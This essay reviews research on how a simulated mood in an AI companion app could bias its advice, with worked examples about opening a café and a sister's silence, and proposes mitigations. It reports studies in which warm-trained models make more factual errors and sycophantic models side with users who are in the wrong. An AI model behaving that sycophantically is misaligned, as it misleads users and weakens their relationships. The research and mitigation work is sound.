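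This resembles Forgas's finding that mood influences people more when they think harder. But Lin and colleagues also steered the models in a random direction with no emotional meaning, which moved their choices about as far as the emotions did. Reasoning increased this movement in 19 of the 23 models. With reasoning, only nine models moved further in the direction that emotions push people. Reasoning therefore seems to amplify disturbances in general, whereas Forgas's affect infusion model predicts a larger effect that specifically matches the mood.

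Longer reasoning doesn't always increase the effect of emotional material, either. Chun and Elkins found no shift in two reasoning models. One explanation for these results is that reasoning helps a model act on whatever the prompt makes important. A model given an explicit rule can keep an emotional story out of its decision, but one told to simulate fear can treat that instruction as a reason to refuse a gamble. The effect of longer reasoning on the companion may depend on whether its prompt presents the mood as a character detail or as something to act on.

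### Naming the cause and discounting the mood

No experiment seems to have told a companion the irrelevant cause of its mood and then measured its judgement. The closest evidence comes from telling models to disregard other information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the models' answers with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt.

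The table shows how far answers were, on average, from those of a model that had never seen the information. The distances are in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds of a "yes" by the same factor.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

For Qwen, a shift of 1.34 would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 79 per cent, and a shift of 2.49 would raise it to 92 per cent. The instructions partly reduced the models' tendency to favour particular groups, but they also moved answers further from those the models would have produced without the information, often towards "yes".

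The same could happen with mood. Suppose the companion gives the café a 50 per cent chance with no mood in the prompt, 35 per cent when its mood is low and 65 per cent when it is cheerful. An instruction to ignore its mood might bring both the low and cheerful estimates to 65 per cent. The state-swap difference would then be zero, but each would still be 15 points from the no-mood estimate. Including the no-mood prompt in the test would reveal this.

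Other instructions to avoid bias have had mixed results. In *CogBias* (2026), such instructions raised average accuracy across three models by 6.6 percentage points on questions about framing, but lowered it by 11.6 points on questions about negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information too much weight. Negativity bias is closer to what a gloomy companion might show. Kraishan found that asking models to restate the numbers in a question reduced anchoring by a tiny amount that was not statistically significant.

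People aren't good at disregarding information on request either. Chun and Elkins cite an analysis of 48 studies, which found that evidence still swayed jurors who had been told to disregard it. But in Schwarz and Clore's study, the interviewer didn't ask anyone to disregard their mood. Mentioning the weather was enough to stop mood from affecting people's answers.

A companion's prompt could do the same with the line "you feel downcast because rain cancelled your concert". The tester would compare this with a prompt that includes an equally unpleasant event without linking it to the mood, because the extra gloomy text might itself have an effect. If the explanation reduces the bias only in quick answers, that would be good evidence for the affect infusion model.

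### How predictable the bias is

Within a single model, emotional effects can be quite consistent. Lin and colleagues tested 378 combinations of game, emotion, steering strength and model, using three Qwen2.5 models. They ran each combination repeatedly, with some randomness in the answers. About two-thirds of the combinations produced a statistically significant shift, and the direction changed between repeats in only 71.

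Models differ in how closely they follow the human pattern. Emotions shifted Qwen2.5's choices partly in the directions seen in people. They shifted Gemma 3's choices about as much as the average model's, but with almost no tendency towards the human pattern.

A developer who finds that a low mood lowers the companion's estimate for the café by 15 percentage points can expect a similar bias with the same model and prompt, but needs to repeat the test after changing either. Theories of human mood give some reason to expect a frightened companion to be cautious and a sad one to suspect a grudge behind the sister's silence. They are a weaker guide than testing because they can't yet predict how large either effect will be, or whether a particular model will show it at all.

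## What this predicts for advice, and what limits the bias

A companion's mood should affect some kinds of advice more than others. The table gives predictions for a large recent model whose prompt contains a short mood line such as "you feel downcast today". A small effect means that the companion's judgements at moods of −0.6 and +0.6 differ by up to about 5 percentage points, or by a similarly slight amount if they aren't expressed as percentages. A moderate effect means a difference of 5 to 15 points. No experiment has measured these differences in a companion, so the predictions are based on research on people and on experiments that gave models an emotion in other ways.

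| Kind of advice | At −0.6 | At +0.6 | Expected size | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of risk | Lower chance of success, more caution | Higher chance of success, less caution | Moderate | Medium |
| Readings of other people's ambiguous behaviour | More worrying or hostile | Kinder, unless the user already suspects the worst | Moderate | Medium for low moods, low for high ones |
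| Moral blame | Harsher if the mood resembles anger, otherwise little change | More lenient towards the user | Small, or moderate for anger | Low |
| The user's own worth | Less praise | More praise | Small | Low |
| Plain facts | Little or no change | More agreement with the user's mistakes | Almost none, unless the user is mistaken | High for low moods, medium for high ones |

### Estimates of risk

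Suppose the companion gives the café a 50 per cent chance with no mood in its prompt, 46 per cent at −0.6 and 54 per cent at +0.6. (These figures and the sums of money below are invented.) If the café succeeds, the user gains an amount *G*, and if it fails, the user loses an amount *L*. Opening it pays on average if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

p > L/(G + L)

If *G* and *L* are both $40,000, the break-even point is 50 per cent, so the companion advises against opening the café on the low day and recommends it on the cheerful one. If *G* is $80,000 instead, the break-even point falls to 33 per cent and the companion recommends opening on both days.

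A biased estimate therefore changes the advice only when the decision is close, and a wrong choice then does little harm on average. If the no-mood estimate is correct, a 4-point error leads to the wrong recommendation only for cafés within 4 points of break-even. With $40,000 to gain or lose, such a mistake costs at most 0.04 × $80,000, or $3,200, on average.

A change in the companion's caution could cost the user much more. A frightened companion might put a better café's chances at 70 per cent, just as it would with no mood, but still advise against opening it. A user who followed this advice would give up $16,000 on average. Tak and colleagues' small model behaved much like this when prompted to be afraid.

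The prediction is therefore firmer for a companion whose low state looks like fear than for one that is only gloomy. An angry companion might even encourage the user to take the risk. In Ho and colleagues' card game, induced emotions had no reliable effect on the models' results, which is a reason not to expect a large bias from every mood.

### Readings of other people's behaviour

The companion has less evidence when it has to explain the sister's silence. To use invented figures again, it might put the chance that the silence is harmless at 70 per cent with no mood, 60 per cent at a mood of −0.6 and 75 per cent at +0.6. On the low day it might suggest that the user ask her what they have done wrong, and on the cheerful day it might suggest sending her a photo and waiting.

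A gloomy reading can also help make itself true. The café's customers won't know what the companion predicted, but the sister will see the message the user sends because of the prediction. A message such as "Why are you ignoring me?" could start the quarrel the companion thought it had detected. But the user can ask her why she is silent, so a companion that recommends a friendly phone call does little harm even if its estimate is wrong.

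A cheerful mood could bias the companion's interpretation in either direction. Mood congruence predicts a kinder view of the sister. But positive emotion vectors also make a model more likely to agree with the user, so a user who writes "she's obviously punishing me" might get agreement instead of reassurance. The companion's estimate might then be 55 per cent at +0.6, lower than on the gloomy day.

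### Blame, worth and facts

Valence predicts moral blame poorly. Anger made Tak and colleagues' model recommend harsher punishments, whereas sad students in one of Forgas's studies blamed themselves more but didn't blame others. As an invented example, suppose the companion rates how wrong the sister is to stay silent, from 1 to 7. It might give 3.5 with no mood, 3.3 at a valence of +0.6, and at −0.6 either 3.6 if the emotion is sadness or 4.3 if it is anger.

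A user who asks whether it's selfish to spend savings that a partner also relies on is asking the companion to judge them. A cheerful companion may make excuses for the user, because agreeing with them and judging leniently lead to the same answer. With its mood at −0.6, the same companion might do little more than leave out the excuses.

Questions about the user's own worth include "am I cut out to run a business?" and "has she stopped writing because I'm not worth the trouble?" Low mood in people mostly harms their view of themselves. If a model imitates this, a companion at −0.6 would criticise itself rather than the user. Its training to support users should also keep it from saying anything harsh. It would more likely give weaker encouragement. At +0.6 the companion might say that the user has exactly the right character for a café and that any sister would be lucky to have them. At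 −0.6 it might mention only that the user is organised and that the sister has written before. No experiment has measured this in either direction.

Mood should barely affect a companion's answers about plain facts, such as whether the lease allows a rent increase, because emotional text has had little effect on models' accuracy when a question has a definite answer. Two exceptions are likely. If the software selects memories by mood, a companion at −0.6 might not receive the note that the sister is travelling this week, so it couldn't mention it. And if the user says something false, such as that the landlord pays for repairs, a cheerful companion may be more likely to agree.

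### When the user sets the companion's mood

A companion's mood comes largely from the user, because the software calculates it by appraising the user's messages, whereas a human friend's bad mood often has nothing to do with the person asking for advice. If a user writes gloomily about the café all evening, the companion's valence falls, and the companion may then give the café worse odds. This sounds to the user like a second opinion, though it partly reflects the user's own gloom.

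This weakens one of the main benefits of asking someone else. Suppose the user's gloom lowers their own estimate by *m* points and lowers the companion's by *k* times as much. If the user settles on a figure halfway between the two estimates, the remaining error is

(1 + k)m/2

Asking the companion halves the error when *k* is 0 and doesn't reduce it when *k* is 1. With made-up values of 10 points for *m* and 0.4 for *k*, the user is still 7 points too pessimistic after asking. Asking several friends with unrelated moods would help more, because one friend's low mood would tend to offset another's good mood.

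The timing makes this worse because people tend to bring up a sister's silence when it is upsetting them, so the companion's mood may be lowest just when they ask for advice. Likewise, a user who has had a wonderful day at a friend's café may raise the companion's mood and then ask whether to resign tomorrow. If the companion's replies also feed back into its mood, that mood can settle further from neutral than the user's messages alone would move it.

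In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a two-day pilot with 119 people for a study of relationship advice. The model had no stored mood but escalated the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. They don't report how often the escalation happened, but it suggests that a companion with a mood could magnify the user's feelings rather than merely return them.

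The advice can also depend on how the user has treated the companion. A user who was curt on Monday might hear on Tuesday that the café will probably fail, while one who gave the companion a gift might hear that the café has a good chance. Human friends also hold grudges, but most people can recognise a grudge and allow for it. A user has no reason to think that the companion's estimate of the café's chances depends on how they spoke to it the day before. If they did suspect this, they might start flattering the companion before asking anything important.

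### When the mood is information

A companion's low state may deserve some influence on its advice if it sums up weeks of the user's distress. Suppose the user has slept badly since the spring, stopped seeing friends and sounded hopeless in most conversations. A good adviser would consider whether this person can cope with opening a café now, and might suggest waiting. A companion that ignored all this and gave only an upbeat assessment of the finances would give worse advice.

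So the same state can be integral to one question and incidental to another. The user's exhaustion is relevant to whether they should resign this month, much less relevant to how many customers walk past the shop, and irrelevant to whether the sister's phone is broken. It may help explain the sister's silence if the user's distress has worn her out, but the companion would need evidence of that.

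Even for the question about resigning, the companion's own mood is a poor record of the user's distress. The line "you feel downcast" doesn't show whether the cause was six weeks of insomnia, one rude message or a simulated rainy day. If the prompt instead says "the user has mentioned poor sleep in 14 of the last 20 conversations", the model has a specific fact to reason from, and the user can correct it. Adding a downcast mood to that prompt contributes little except the risk of counting the same distress twice.

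Fang and colleagues found some evidence that a record of the user's feelings is useful. In 38 scenarios, they compared replies based on several turns of the user's emotional history with replies based only on the latest message. Replies based on the longer history won 17 times and lost twice, with no consistent winner in the other 19. The comparison was exploratory, and in 18 per cent of the scenarios the judge's verdict depended on the order of the replies. But the history tracked the user's emotions, not the companion's, so the result supports keeping the user's emotional record separate from the companion's own emotional state.

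### Warm models make more mistakes

The best evidence on how a pleasant manner affects advice comes from models trained to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the models about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

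The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on the medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge.

The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
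|---|---|
| Question only | 7.43 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| Question with a false belief | 11 |

Retraining alone doesn't explain these results. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models to reply coldly and directly instead, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were also shorter, but the error rate still rose by about 7 points after adjusting for length. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those tests could miss the problem.

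A sad user with a mistaken idea about the lease therefore seems especially likely to get a wrong answer from a warm companion. But a warm disposition differs from a stored mood of +0.6 because it comes from training, which changes the model's weights. It therefore affects every reply whatever the stored valence is, and a state-swap test wouldn't reveal it. Warmth is also an attitude towards the user rather than a pleasant mood, so a companion can be very kind at −0.6, or too self-satisfied at +0.6 to notice that the user is worried.

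Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report a closer comparison in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper. They left the weights of two models unchanged and put the instructions to be warm in the prompt, where a companion app would put a mood. Errors still rose, but less consistently and by smaller amounts. The largest increases were 12 points for Llama-70B and 14 for Qwen-32B, when the user stated a false belief. An instruction to validate the user is much more direct than "you feel cheerful today", so a mood line would probably increase errors by less.

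### Agreement and its effect on users

A companion's sycophantic advice could affect the user's relationship with the sister. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

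In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Two experiments with imagined conflicts, involving 1,605 people, found larger effects. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

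In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the replies for an explanation. The sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If a cheerful companion does the same, it might never suggest that the sister could be ill, busy or hurt by something the user said.

People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. A developer who judged advice by user ratings could therefore conclude that cheerful moods were improving it even if they were harming it.

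As with warmth, the agreement Cheng and colleagues measured is mostly a stable tendency that comes from training. Nobody has shown that a stored mood raises or lowers it. If a good mood did raise it, the increase would add to an already high level.

### Whether people act on the advice

Biased advice does harm mainly when people follow it, and many people seem to follow what models tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and Limbic, a medical AI company. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

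Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. The rate was 65 per cent for careers and 70.5 per cent for relationships. It stayed above 60 per cent when the advice was hard to reverse or had serious consequences. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and a companion that remembers months of conversations has far more such information.

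A larger version of the trial had similar results. It involved 6,474 people and three models, according to the Japanese news report *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* (山下, 2026). Between 74.6 and 79.3 per cent of those who discussed a problem followed the advice, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who talked about hobbies.

Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. In Luettgau and colleagues' first trial, people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the researchers' filter stopped those from reaching anyone. Biased advice about a café could easily pass such a filter, because "keep your job for now" sounds safe whether or not it is biased.

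These percentages overstate how much a mood could change people's lives. People reported their own behaviour, and some would have done what the model suggested anyway. Suppose 1,000 users ask about a career change and the companion's mood reverses its recommendation for 50 of them (an invented figure). If 65 per cent of those 50 follow it, about 32 people act on the reversed recommendation, and some of them would have made the same choice without it.

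An experiment that observed an actual decision found no effect of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. People may already know how they feel about giving to charity, whereas someone asking about a café is often undecided. Still, trust in an adviser isn't proof that the adviser influences decisions.

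Repeated use may increase that influence. In the main study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One version of the model had access to earlier conversations, another to a profile based on a survey, and a third to no information about the user. People felt closer to the model each day, found it more useful and became slightly more willing to take its advice. This happened with all three versions, so most of the change seems to come from repeated use rather than personalisation. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the change could come from answering the same questions every day.

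After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, but its instructions were already different, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain the result. By the end of the study, people who had used the version with memory were more likely than those who had used the impersonal one to accept plausible suggestions in a separate task, but no more likely to accept impossible ones. A mood-biased reading of the sister's silence would be plausible, so memory might make users slightly more likely to believe it.

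The same study found that people became less comfortable asking other people for advice after using the version with memory or the impersonal version, but not after using the survey version. If companions have the same effect, users may stop asking friends who could point out that the companion has been oddly negative about the café all week.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 public prompts and found that people increasingly hand over subjective personal questions to models, including whether to quit a job. It also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. Many hadn't realised how often they did this, and some were unhappy when they saw the results.

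AI models often give quite good advice, which a mood might spoil. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with highly rated Reddit comments about self-discipline. They ranked the models' replies higher without being told which were which. But in a separate survey of 148 students, many preferred to discuss a personal problem with a friend-like character or an ordinary chatbot instead of a coach, and friend-like characters are the most likely to have moods.

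On factual questions, the main danger may be that advice makes people too sure of themselves. In a study reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent. Likewise, a user who would otherwise have admitted not knowing why the sister was silent might adopt the companion's explanation.

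### Deciding before adding the mood

The most promising remedy is for the app to get the model's judgement before adding the mood to the prompt. On Tuesday, it would first send the question about the café with the relevant facts and memories, chosen by topic alone. The model would return an estimate, a recommendation and the main reasons on each side. The app would then add the mood and ask the model to express that judgement in the companion's voice.

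This works only if the first prompt also leaves out other traces of the mood, including gloomy replies from earlier in the conversation. If the user's distress is relevant, the app can include it as a fact about the user.

No experiment has tested this approach with a companion's mood, but it avoids telling the model to ignore the mood. That instruction could distort the model's answers further, as a similar one did in Christian and Mazor's test with race and gender.

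The second step could let the bias back in. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm training replies were meant to keep the original content, yet models trained on them made more errors. Training a model is different from rewriting a single answer, but the finding is a reason to check the rewrite. The app can automatically compare the estimate and recommendation before and after it. The app also needs to check the reasons, because a gloomy rewrite might keep the 50 per cent estimate but leave the empty shop next door out of the café's advantages. The extra call costs money and adds a delay, so an app might use it only when the user asks for advice.

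### Confining the mood to style

An easier approach is to state in the prompt that the mood may change the companion's tone but not its judgements. This rule comes from Fang and colleagues and is untested.

Instructions can prevent some emotional effects. Akbulut and colleagues changed their instructions, ran further pilots and were satisfied that they had dealt with the escalation. But they checked the general emotional tone of the conversations, which is easier to see than a café estimate that is 4 points too low. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a model's style and accuracy are not independent, so developers can't assume that a rule about style will keep the content accurate.

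Making every reply sound neutral would do even less. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some of the 804 participants read sycophantic advice in a warm, human-like style and others read it in a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly change how much the advice affected their judgement. A flat tone would hide the companion's low mood from the user without making its judgement of the sister any fairer.

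### Fading and resets

Developers can also make moods fade faster, so that Monday's gloom has mostly gone by Tuesday. If the state starts at *a* and should be no larger than *ε* after a time Δt, its half-life *T* must satisfy

T ≤ Δt / log₂(|a|/ε)

A state of −0.6 fades to −0.1 within 12 hours only if its half-life is about 4.6 hours or less. A full reset before each session clears the state immediately.

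Both methods work on the stored number by arithmetic, but they leave other traces of the mood in place. For example, a remembered conversation about a bad Monday can still make Tuesday's prompt gloomy. Neither method helps if the user's messages lower the mood and the question about the sister follows ten minutes later, which may be the most common case.

Resets also remove some of the continuity that moods are meant to provide. An app could avoid this by keeping the stored mood for greetings and small talk and treating it as zero whenever the user asks for advice. It would then have to recognise requests for advice, including indirect ones such as "she still hasn't written".

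### Naming the cause and telling the user

The prompt could also name the mood's cause, such as a cancelled concert. Knowing the cause can stop a mood from biasing people, but this is untested on companions and could backfire when the cause is the user. A prompt that says "You feel low because the user was rude to you" gives the model a reason to be unkind about the café. If the cause is the user's own distress, naming it might at least show the model that the gloom is not separate evidence.

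Finally, the app could warn the user that the companion's mood may affect its advice, though the evidence on general warnings is discouraging. Luettgau and colleagues told participants clearly that the advice came from a language model and should be treated with caution, yet three-quarters of those who discussed a problem reported following it. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read the same replies, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label made no significant difference to how sycophantic advice affected them.

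A warning about mood might work better because it gives the user a specific reason to doubt a specific answer. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, so saying "I'm a bit low today" might reduce the companion's influence by making it seem less objective. But the disclosure could also lead the user to comfort the companion, or to dismiss a sound warning about the accounts as gloom.

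The user would learn more from seeing both estimates, such as 46 per cent with the mood and 50 per cent without it. But an app that can calculate the second figure could simply use it in the advice.
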